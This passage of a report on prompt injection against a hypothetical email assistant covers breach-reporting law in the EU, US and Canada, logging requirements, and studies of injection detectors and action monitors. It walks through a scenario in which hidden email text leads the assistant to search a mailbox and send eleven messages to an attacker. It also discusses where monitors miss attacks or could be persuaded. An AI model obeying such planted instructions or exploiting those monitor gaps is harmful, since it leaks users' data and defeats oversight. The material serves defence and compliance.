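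The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware, not when it receives an alert. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the Commission published in July, explains that a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, as in the guidance on GDPR breach notices. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the reporting platform does not record when the manufacturer became aware, but for severe incidents it asks when the manufacturer detected the problem. Fernhill should therefore log the times of both detection and awareness, because a regulator will see the gap between detection and report and may ask about it.

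Fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Small firms, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff, cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to send the warning.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have monitoring and testing duties. Their products must record relevant internal activity, such as access to data, and let users opt out of this recording. According to Orrick, manufacturers must keep testing for the whole support period, generally at least five years, and repeating the same tests at intervals is not enough. They must review the tests as new threats appear, so a fixed list of last year's injections would not meet the requirement.

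### Why an online service may fall outside

The Act applies to software that a company supplies for customers to run on their own systems, for example by downloading or installing it. Orrick reports that the Act "regularly" does not cover software that users access remotely. If Fernhill's customers use the assistant only through a browser, Fernhill probably has no duties under the Act.

A phone app, however, would bring the harness on Fernhill's servers, which sent the stolen messages, within the Act. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, a product includes its "remote data processing", meaning processing at a distance that the manufacturer designed, or had someone else design, and that the product needs in order to work. The Act gives the example of a service that a mobile app depends on. The model, which requested the sending, might stay outside the Act, because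 the Act excludes cloud services that someone else designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

An online service that isn't covered by the Cyber Resilience Act may fall under the NIS2 directive, another EU cybersecurity law. NIS2 covers medium-sized and larger cloud companies, including those that sell software as a service. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later. They must also tell customers without undue delay if the incident is likely to harm the service they receive. Under the Commission's implementing rules, an incident at a cloud service is significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data, so the theft at Fernhill would probably qualify. Neither law would usually cover a company with 20 staff whose product runs only in the browser.

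### Personal data breaches under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to personal data no matter what software handles it. It divides companies into controllers, which decide why and how to use the data, and processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. For the manager's mail, the employer is the controller and Fernhill is a processor. If Fernhill used customers' messages for its own purposes, such as training a new product, it would become a controller for that use.

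A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other things. The assistant sent eleven of the manager's messages to a stranger, which meets this definition if the messages contained personal data, as business emails nearly always do. This is true even though the assistant used the manager's own access rights.

As processor, Fernhill must notify the employer of a breach "without undue delay". The GDPR sets no deadline in hours for this step, so an employer that wants one has to put it in the contract. The employer then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under European guidelines, a controller normally becomes aware when its processor tells it. If the risk to people is high, the employer must also inform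 them without undue delay, including the suppliers' staff who wrote to the manager, most of whom have never heard of Fernhill.

Controllers have to document every breach, even those they don't have to report. Both controllers and processors must keep security appropriate to the risk and test it regularly. The GDPR does not expressly require a log of every tool call, but without one Fernhill could not tell the employer which messages had gone. In November 2025 the Commission proposed requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, so companies should check which text is in force when they write their procedures.

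### Security claims in the United States and Canada

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to tell users about prompt injection, but federal law restricts what they can claim. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, whether or not the company intended to mislead them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.

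The FTC has applied this to security many times. In 2020 it alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for video meetings while keeping keys that could have let it read their content. In a 2024 case closer to prompt injection, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, lacked evidence for its claim that photos and videos could not fool its product. Both companies settled.

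The statement "Hidden instructions cannot trick our assistant" would be the same kind of claim, and it would be false for any current language model. Narrower statements can mislead too. If Fernhill's detector stopped 99% of a fixed list of old attacks, "blocks 99% of prompt injections" would imply a level of protection Fernhill had never tested. A general promise of "bank-grade security" could be deceptive if Fernhill knew that one email could empty a mailbox.

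This law, awkwardly, makes it harder to pursue a company that says nothing about security than one that publishes a figure regulators can check. Silence still carries some legal risk, because the FTC can also treat poor security as an unfair practice and because an omission can make a company's other claims misleading.

Every US state also has a data breach notification law. These laws typically cover narrower categories of data than the GDPR, such as a name with a Social Security number, or an email address with its password. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, with some exceptions. Whether the theft at Fernhill triggered a duty to notify would depend on what the eleven messages contained.

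Canada's Competition Act is stricter about claims of product performance. A company that makes one to the public must base it on an adequate and proper test, and has to prove that it did. Canada's federal privacy law requires an organisation to notify the Privacy Commissioner and the people affected as soon as feasible if a breach creates a real risk of significant harm. The organisation must also keep a record of every breach for two years.

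### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decided

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

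British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and was liable for negligent misrepresentation. The linked page was no defence, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

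Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information without being attacked, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Still, the case makes it hard for a company to argue that its AI is a separate party. If a poisoned email made Fernhill's assistant present false bank details as a supplier's, Fernhill could not expect to succeed by blaming the assistant. Unlike Air Canada, it could point to the criminal who wrote the email. A court would then probably ask whether Fernhill should have foreseen the attack and what precautions it took. After years of published warnings, it would be easy to prove that Fernhill should have foreseen it.

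### Voluntary standards in the UK and Europe

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code cites indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs its own security rules. Under the code, Fernhill has the duties of both a "developer", which creates or adapts a model or system, and a "system operator", which embeds or deploys one in its own infrastructure.

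One of its thirteen principles concerns monitoring. Operators should log user and system actions and analyse the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour. Operators and developers should also watch for sudden or gradual changes in performance that could affect security. If Fernhill had followed this principle, it would have had a record of the assistant's search for passwords and a reason to look at it.

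Under another principle, operators should explain to end users in accessible language how the system uses and stores data. They should also describe its limitations and possible failures, and tell users about security-relevant updates. Developers and operators should help users contain the damage during and after an incident, following a procedure set out in the contract. This principle is broader than the breach laws because it also covers what users are told before an incident.

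ETSI, a European standards organisation, based its standard EN 304 223 on the UK code and kept the thirteen principles, including those on monitoring and on informing users. Like the code, the standard is voluntary. Under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a company can be presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. Following EN 304 223 does not give a company this presumption. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU had not listed any standards for the Cyber Resilience Act by late July 2026.

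Neither document sets a deadline in hours or a minimum detection rate, but both can still have legal effects. An employer can make compliance with EN 304 223 a term of its contract with Fernhill, so that breaching the standard breaches the contract. If Fernhill advertises that it follows the standard, the FTC can check whether it does.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is also voluntary, but it deals specifically with agents. It first advises organisations to choose suitable tasks, limit the agent's tools, data access and autonomy, and decide which actions need a person's approval. It then advises them to test the agent before release, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards.

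The framework distinguishes between people who only deal with an agent, such as the customers of a company that uses one, and people who work with an agent as part of their job. The first group should know what the agent can do, what data it can access and whom to contact if it goes wrong. The second group also needs training, so that they can supervise the agent and keep their own skills.

An auditor applying the two approaches to Fernhill would start in different places. The UK code and EN 304 223 cover access controls, but they cover logs and communication more fully. Under the Singapore framework, the auditor would start by asking why an assistant summarising the night's mail could search five years of it and write to strangers.

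### One leak, hour by hour

Suppose Fernhill is an EU company with 60 staff and offers a phone app and a browser version. On Tuesday morning, its assistant sends the eleven messages to the attacker. The messages include personal data, and one contains a password-reset link that still works.

| Time | What happens | Legal effect | How clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 08:30 | The assistant sends the messages | No clock starts, because nobody knows | Clear |
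| Wednesday 10:00 | A detector flags the unknown recipient | Fernhill must investigate promptly | Mostly clear; an alert alone is probably not awareness |
| Wednesday 14:00, hour 0 | An analyst reads the logs and confirms the theft | Fernhill is now aware | Clear |
| Wednesday 16:00, hour 2 | Fernhill tells the employer | Fernhill meets its GDPR duty; the employer's 72 hours begin | Clear |
| Thursday 14:00, hour 24 | Early warning due | Cyber Resilience Act for the app; NIS2 for the online service | **Unclear** which applies, and whether the event is a vulnerability, an incident or both |
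| Saturday 14:00, hour 72 | Fuller notice due | Same laws | **Unclear** for the same reasons |
| Saturday 16:00, hour 74 | The employer's notice to its data protection authority is due | GDPR | Clear, because a working reset link puts someone at risk |
| Monday, day 5 | Fernhill makes users approve all outgoing mail | A 14-day period for the final vulnerability report begins | **Unclear** whether this counts as a mitigation |
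| Day 19 | Final vulnerability report due | Cyber Resilience Act | **Unclear**, as above |
| One month after Saturday's notice | Final incident report due | Cyber Resilience Act or NIS2 | **Unclear** which applies |

The table gives no fixed time for notices to the people affected, because the law requires only that they be prompt. Fernhill must inform the app's users under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the employer must inform the people whose data is in the messages under the GDPR if the risk to them is high. The AI Act requires no further report, since the assistant is not high-risk. If Fernhill had opened the alert on Friday instead of Wednesday, it could not safely claim that its time to report began on Friday. The European guidelines allow a short investigation before a company is considered aware, but they do not excuse leaving warnings unread.

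### Vulnerability, incident or neither

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. In Fernhill's case, the vulnerability was probably in the harness, which let a summarising task search the archive and send mail without approval. That was a flaw in Fernhill's own product that Fernhill could fix. The model's tendency to obey hidden text also sounds like a susceptibility, but every product built on a language model shares it, no update removes it, and Fernhill's model may not be part of the regulated product.

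From December 2027, the Act bars manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If a model's susceptibility to injection counted as one by itself, nobody could lawfully sell an email agent as an installed app in the EU. The Act's definition lets regulators avoid this result, because a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. Orrick notes that the Commission accepts some remaining risk, but that a manufacturer may have to change a product's design, functions or purpose if it cannot address a risk any other way. On that reading, Fernhill could sell an assistant that an attacker can mislead but cannot use to send mail.

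The theft is easier to classify as an incident. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to keep sensitive or important data confidential, and supplier contracts and reset links are both sensitive and important. An incident is also severe if it leads to malicious code running in the product. The Act does not define malicious code, so injected text might qualify, but Fernhill does not need that argument when data has visibly leaked.

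Other attacks are harder to classify. If the harness blocks the outgoing message, the event looks like a near miss, which Fernhill may report voluntarily. If a researcher demonstrates the attack on a test account, there is a vulnerability to repair but no malicious actor, so the 24-hour duty does not apply. Barracuda's invoice email is the most difficult case. Fernhill's assistant might repeat the false payment details in a summary, leading the manager to pay the attacker. No message would have leaked, and perhaps no personal data would have changed, so there may be no breach under the GDPR. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the summary may count as data whose integrity the product failed to protect, or only as a wrong answer. Fernhill might therefore have no legal duty to tell anyone, even though the employer could lose more money than in the theft.

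When in doubt, Fernhill should send the early warning, because missing the deadline can lead to a fine. The form requires little information at that stage, and under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability.

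## Recording agent behaviour and detecting attacks automatically

Most of the legal deadlines start when someone at Fernhill confirms an attack, which requires records. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) gives three reasons to monitor an agent: to work out afterwards what went wrong, to spot anomalies while it runs, and to establish accountability. A complete log is often enough to explain an attack afterwards, but stopping one in progress also requires automated checks, because people can't read a million items a day.

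### What the log has to contain

An investigator who opens Fernhill's log a month after the theft needs to know what the manager asked for, what text reached the model, what the model did next and why the harness allowed it. That requires seven kinds of record.

- The user's request, word for word, with the user's identity and the time. Without it, nobody can tell a stolen message from one that the manager asked the assistant to send.
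- Every outside item the model read, and its source. For an email, this means the sender, the message's identification number and the result of any check that the sending domain is genuine. Fernhill needs both the original and the text the model received, because its harness strips out formatting. Only the original shows that the attacker hid a paragraph in white on white.
- Every tool call, with its arguments and result. "Sent an email" is of little use without the recipient and the contents.
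- Every change to the assistant's memory, if it has one, and the item that led to the change. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injected instruction can sit in memory and reappear in a later task, by which time the original email may be gone.
- The permissions in use at each step.
- Approvals, including what the screen showed the person who approved. An empty entry is also evidence, because it shows that the harness asked nobody.
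- The versions of the model, the standing instructions, the harness and the detectors, with each detector's score and alarm threshold. Without them, Fernhill can't rerun the attack on the same system to find out whether a repair works.

Every entry also needs an accurate time and a shared task number, so that an investigator can put the steps in order. Here is how the log of that morning might look:

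| Time, Tuesday | Event | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30:02 | Request | Purchasing manager: "Summarise my overnight mail." Model version 4.1, standing instructions version 212, harness version 37 |
| 08:30:03 | Tool call | Fetch unread mail. Permission: read whole mailbox. Approval: none required |
| 08:30:04 | Items read | 40 emails. Item 17: first contact from this sender, two visible lines, 94 hidden words. Detector score 0.31, threshold 0.90 |
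| 08:30:09 | Tool call | Search all dates for "password reset" and "contract". Permission: read whole mailbox. Approval: none required. Result: 11 messages |
| 08:30:14 | Tool call | Send the 11 messages to address A. No earlier correspondence with address A. Permission: send as manager. Approval: none required |
| 08:30:19 | Output | Summary of 39 emails, without item 17 |
| 08:30:19 | Memory | No change |

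The search came five seconds after the model read item 17, and the search terms match the hidden words. This is strong evidence, though not quite proof, that item 17 caused the search. To confirm it, Fernhill can rerun the task on a test account with and without item 17. It should run each version several times, because a model can respond differently to identical input.

### What six national agencies ask of vendors and operators

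In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Its monitoring advice is for vendors and operators of agents. Fernhill is a vendor and also runs the harness, so most of the advice applies to it directly.

The guide's most useful recommendation is that companies monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. A monitor that covered only the manager's request and the assistant's answer would have recorded an ordinary question and a tidy summary. The guide lists what to monitor: user prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions, actions, and changes to identities and privileges.

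It also asks for several kinds of automated checking:

- rules or behavioural baselines that raise an alert or pause the agent
- checks for a mismatch between what the agent said it would do and what it did
- a comparison of its current goals with the approved ones before it acts
- independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against the system logs

Logging should be on by default, and a person should be able to read records of tool use. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them.

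A guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrates another problem: when an attacker hijacks a procurement agent, the audit logs look normal because the agent acts under a trusted identity. The same would happen at the manager's employer, where the mail server would record only that the manager had sent an email. The guide recommends giving each agent its own identity, which would let the employer distinguish the assistant's messages from the manager's.

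The guide notes that full logs are large, repetitive and hard to search, and it recommends efficient storage. It doesn't specify how long to keep logs, how accurate a detector should be or which measures to adopt first. A small company could take a year to implement all the measures, so Fernhill should start with complete records of tool calls. The harness already handles every call, and data can leave only through tool calls or the assistant's answer.

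### Detectors on incoming content

The most common automated check is a small AI model that scans each email, web page or tool result for text resembling an injected instruction before the main model processes it. This can stop an attack early and requires no change to the assistant, but the small model usually isn't given the user's request. Without that context, "Please send the contract to our new accountant" is hard to classify, because it might be an attack or a normal request from a colleague.

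Published accuracy figures for these detectors vary widely. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a detector with 98.49% accuracy and a 0.5% false positive rate, measured on 465 records. Those records resembled the ones used to build it, which made the test much easier than real use.

Liu (2026) designed a harder test in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. The study used AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a model, which guaranteed harmless results, then planted known attacks in the data and ran the calls again. A third dataset, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and code with and without planted instructions.

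The study compared fifteen detectors. For the detection figures, Liu set each detector's alarm threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless items in that set. The last column shows false positives on harmless AgentDojo results at the detectors' default settings.

| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | False positives, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
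| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% |

A company that chose a detector by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which missed 98% of the AgentDojo attacks. Liu traced PIGuard's high score to its training data, which included more than a thousand complete BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs had no such overlap with any of the three sets, but its training data included documents and tool results with planted instructions. The form of the training text seems to matter more than whether it includes a particular attack. PIGuard's training data contained most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and PIGuard caught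 those sentences no more often than the ones it had not been trained on.

The detectors also make odd mistakes on harmless text. PIGuard gave the tool result "Password updated" the maximum attack score. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks. An assistant receives an email as a record with labelled fields, so Fernhill can't rely on a false positive rate measured on plain prose. Removing the field names cut PIGuard's false positive rate on one set from 20.0% to 6.7%, but at a 1% false positive rate it still caught only 3% of the attacks.

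Other tests found the same trade-off:

- Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested detectors on kinds of data they had not trained on. ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of indirect injections with 4.2% false positives. A detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless text.
- The same study asked a general-purpose model to judge about 10,000 prompts, using four differently worded sets of instructions. Detection of indirect injections ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9%.
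- *PIDS-Bench* (2026) used harmless texts that contained security vocabulary. Three detectors often scored them as near-certain attacks, and no choice of alarm threshold removed the trade-off.
- *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test for agents that use the web, found that detectors generally caught explicit instructions well. Combining several detectors worked substantially better than the best single one on malicious emails and messages.

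*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) is the study closest to Fernhill's product. The researchers used more than 460,000 attack emails from a two-phase public contest in which people tried to trick an email assistant. When they mixed the phases and tested on a random sample, their detector predicted fairly well which emails would get past the assistant's defences. It scored 0.82 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching attacks and penalises false alarms. When they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, the score fell to 0.46. The detector relied on word frequencies, so a stronger one might do better, but a provider's detector always has to catch attacks newer than those it was trained on.

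Hashmi and colleagues reduced the detector's false alarms by adding harmless texts that contained words such as "ignore" to its training. One version had flagged 65.2% of such texts, and after the change it flagged 0.6%. The test texts came from the same collection as the new training texts, so the improvement on Fernhill's own mail will probably be smaller. Some attacks contain little that looks suspicious. In a sample of the detector's errors, 44% were missed attacks that manipulated the boundaries of the conversation, often by imitating an ordinary meeting confirmation.

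### Detectors on proposed actions

A detector can instead check each tool call before the harness runs it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a detector for a coding agent. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files or web pages the agent has read. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger, the detector can still block the tool call because the user didn't ask the agent to send them.

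Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from this detector, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. Fernhill can do the same and still follow the six agencies' advice to monitor internal reasoning. It can log the model's reasoning for investigators, where the developer makes it available, and withhold it from the detector that decides whether to send an email.

The check has two stages. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first one flagged.

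| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Test material | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 1,000 artificial attempts |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is rough because it comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, and the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. Those actions came from an overeager agent, not an attacker, so they are weak evidence about prompt injection. The artificial thefts are closer to what happened at Fernhill.

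Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The detector blocked 89% of these commands. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research planted artificial attacks in records of real coding work. The detector's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting.

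An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a far worse figure for an earlier version. It gave the agent 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits and examined 253 actions that changed something. The check missed 81% of the dangerous ones, partly because edits to files inside the user's project never reached the detector, so its accuracy made no difference for those edits. The tasks were chosen to be difficult and involved no attacker, so 81% is not a general miss rate.

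Fernhill would have to decide which tool calls to check. Anthropic lets its coding agent read and search files without this check. If Fernhill did the same for mail, the search for "password reset" would run unchecked. The detector would still check the attempt to send the results, which would be hard to justify because the user had asked only for a summary.

A detector that checks an agent's actions is less effective when the attack resembles the user's request. If the manager had asked the assistant to answer every supplier who wrote overnight, a reply to the attacker might look authorised. The detector also has no suspicious tool call to check if a poisoned email only puts false bank details into the summary.

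One remedy is to compare the request, the incoming text and the proposed action. Hashmi and colleagues tried this by checking for emails that asked for an action the user had not requested. At a strict setting, this raised their system's average F1 score across five test sets from 0.35 to 0.41. The same system caught only 2.3% of one set of 1,272 injections aimed at agents' tools. A looser version, without the comparison, caught all of them but also flagged 28% of harmless look-alikes.

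### Fixed rules on data and destinations

Hostile content can mislead a monitor that reads it, as Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) points out, so monitoring is not enough on its own. Fixed rules in the harness, such as a ban on sending mail while the agent is summarising, don't have this weakness because they don't interpret the attacker's text.

Rules can also cover less obvious ways of leaking data. The Frontier Model Forum describes systems that stop an agent from automatically opening any web address that isn't already in a public index. An address made up to carry stolen text won't be in the index. In August 2026, Anthropic described a check on whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination, since the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on the destination. Its detector also has a category of actions it should never approve, including sending secrets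 to outsiders. Unlike a rule in code, that category still depends on the model recognising the action.

A more ambitious approach tracks where each piece of data came from. In CaMeL, a research design that Li and colleagues describe, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted emails but can't call tools. The software labels the second model's output and prevents that output from influencing sensitive operations. At Fernhill, the manager's request would produce a plan to fetch and summarise mail, and nothing in an email could add a step to send mail.

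Someone has to decide in advance which flows of data are legitimate, and this is difficult. A user might ask the assistant to "do whatever Priya's email says", in which case the email has to influence the assistant's plan. Rules about where data can be sent can also block legitimate uses. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent's default settings block uploads to a company's own cloud storage until someone adds it to the trusted list. Allowing an email assistant to write only to approved addresses would prevent many thefts, but the assistant could not be used to find new customers.

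Unless it has a bug, a fixed rule stops every action it covers and no others, so a detection rate is the wrong measure for it. The attacker can still use an approved route, such as the mailbox of a real supplier whose password they have stolen. Fernhill should therefore list every way data can leave the assistant, including calendar invitations and images, and check that a rule or another control covers each one.

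### Comparison with normal behaviour

Fernhill can also compare the assistant's actions with what it usually does for the same person. The theft was unusual because a morning summary had never before included an archive search, the recipient was new and the message contained eleven other messages. This check doesn't need to recognise the attack's wording, so it may catch new methods.

But a new recipient alone is a poor sign of an attack. Suppose Fernhill has 25,000 users and each writes to one new address a week. An alert for every new address would produce about 5,000 alerts each working day, nearly all of them false alarms. Alerts would be much rarer if they covered only new addresses contacted when the user had asked for a summary. Unusual events become useful evidence when Fernhill considers them together with the user's request.

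New users have no history to compare with, and people change jobs, suppliers and habits. An attacker who requests one message a day may also stay within the normal range. The six agencies recommend behavioural baselines but give no detection rates for them. Fernhill would have to measure the rate itself by planting attacks in test accounts.

### Why ten attacks can produce a thousand alerts

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, which Li and colleagues call the base-rate problem. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a low false positive rate as more important than a balanced accuracy score.

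In this hypothetical example, Fernhill processes 1,000,000 items a day, 10 of which are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day, it catches 9.5 attacks and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless items. Fernhill therefore gets about 1,010 alerts a day, and fewer than 1% of them are real attacks.

Now suppose that a second check examines only those alerts, and keeps 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones.

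| | Real attacks | False alarms | Total alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first detector | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 8.6 | 20 | 29 | 30% |

A person could reasonably examine 29 alerts a day. But Fernhill now misses about 1.4 attacks a day, or roughly ten a week, compared with 0.5 a day before. A second check that looks only at alerts can't recover attacks that the first detector missed, so Fernhill needs fixed rules or a detector that monitors the agent's actions to catch those.

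The assumptions are generous. In Liu's tests, the thresholds allowed 1% false positives, which would give Fernhill 10,000 false alarms a day, and even at that rate only some detectors caught most attacks. In Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, the second check kept about 5% of the false alarms. Fernhill would then have about 50 false alarms left instead of 20, and only 15% of its alerts would be real. The result would be worse if both checks made the same mistakes, as they might if trained on the same data.

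The share of alerts that are real also depends on how many attacks arrive. With one attack a day instead of ten, the same two checks would produce about 21 alerts, and only 4% would be real. During a campaign of 1,000 hostile emails, almost every alert would be real. A supplier's figure such as "30% of our alerts are genuine" therefore depends as much on the mail its customers receive as on its detector.

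Before buying a detector, Fernhill should ask how many harmless items the supplier tested it on. A detector that raises no false alarms on 339 harmless items, the number in one of Liu's sets, could still have a false-alarm rate close to 1%. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless items without a false alarm.

Fernhill can do better than that by running a new detector on its own traffic for a day, without letting it block anything, and counting the alerts. Because attacks are so rare, nearly all the alerts will be false, so the total gives a good estimate of the false positive rate without anyone having to read any mail. Measuring how many attacks the detector misses is harder and requires planting test attacks.

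### When to block, pause or only record

The right response to an alert depends on how much harm the action could do, whether it can be undone, and what problems a false alarm would cause. For this reason, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) evaluates detectors by their decisions to allow or block. It notes that false positives interrupt legitimate work and reduce trust in the safeguard.

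Recording without intervening causes almost no delay and loses no work, but it doesn't stop the attack. It suits a new detector whose error rate Fernhill doesn't yet know, and actions that do little harm, such as opening an old email. It is the wrong choice for sending email, because nobody can reliably recall a sent message.

A pause holds the action until somebody decides whether to allow it. If the manager asked the assistant to write to a new supplier and the message has an unusual attachment, a pause delays the manager by perhaps a minute. If Fernhill's staff have to decide and the alert arrives at night, the delay could be hours. Pauses work best for actions that are plausible but serious, as long as there are few enough that people still read the alerts.

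Blocking is best when the action has no plausible connection to the request. The harness can block outgoing mail during a summary with almost no disruption, because almost nobody wants a summary task to send mail. Blocking incoming mail can disrupt many users even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose the million items reach users in morning batches of forty. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 4% of batches would contain at least one harmless email flagged by mistake. If Fernhill stopped the whole task each time, nearly 1,000 of its 25,000 users would get no summary that day.

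Leaving out only the flagged email would be less disruptive, but the assistant would have to tell the user it had done so. Otherwise Fernhill would be hiding an email from the user, as the attacker hid the hostile email from the manager's summary.

Providers have gentler options than removing suspicious incoming content. Anthropic's coding agent still receives suspicious text, but with a warning attached. The six agencies suggest automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Fernhill could combine the two by having the harness remove the assistant's ability to search, send or edit the calendar before the assistant summarises a flagged email. A false alarm would then inconvenience the user very little, and an attack could do little more than distort the summary. I would make this Fernhill's normal response to a suspicious email.

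The harness also needs a rule for whether the agent may continue after a block. Anthropic returns the refusal to the agent and lets it look for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. This approach suits long coding tasks, but twenty refusals would be far too many for Fernhill, because the hostile email is still in the model's input and each retry gives the attacker another chance. If the harness blocks an email, the model might then try a calendar invitation. Fernhill should stop after the first serious refusal, remove the suspect item and start the summary again.

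Checks also take time, even when they raise no alarm. If a detector took 0.2 seconds per email and processed forty emails one after another, the manager would wait eight seconds longer for the summary. Checking the emails at the same time would cut most of that delay, but Li and colleagues warn that even small delays add up when an agent works in many steps. Fernhill can save time by running the fast fixed rules on everything and using the slower model only for serious actions.

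### When the log becomes a second mailbox

A complete log of Fernhill's assistant would be a second copy of its customers' mail. It would gather in one place every customer's password-reset links and contracts, which the attacker wanted. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that protects users' privacy as an open problem. Fernhill can reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy, but some of it will remain.

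The simplest step is to keep different records for different lengths of time. Event records contain times, tool names, recipients, detector scores and versions. They are small and reveal less than the messages, although they still show who writes to whom. Fernhill might keep event records for a year and full text for 30 days, and keep both longer when it opens an investigation. These periods are a judgement, and contracts or laws may require different ones.

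Short retention makes it harder to investigate an attack discovered late. If the theft came to light after ten weeks, the event record would still show that eleven messages went to address A, but the hidden instruction would be gone from the log. The original email might still be in the manager's mailbox, unless the attacker had told the assistant to delete it. Fernhill can also store a fingerprint of each item, a short code calculated from the text. Fernhill can't recreate an email from its fingerprint, but can use it to confirm that a recovered email is the one the model read.

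Few people need access to the full text. Fernhill could require a stated reason and a colleague's approval before anyone opens it, limit each approval to one customer's text for a few hours, and record each time someone opens it. Customers should be able to see that record.

Redaction means removing sensitive details before they enter the log. The harness can replace a password or reset link with a note such as "reset link removed", so an investigator can still see what kind of detail was there. It should not remove the recipient's address or the suspicious instruction, because investigators need them as evidence. Where staff don't need the real address, Fernhill can replace it with a code that stays the same throughout the log, so they can still tell whether one address received mail from fifty users. Automatic redaction will miss some secrets, so the redacted log still needs protection.

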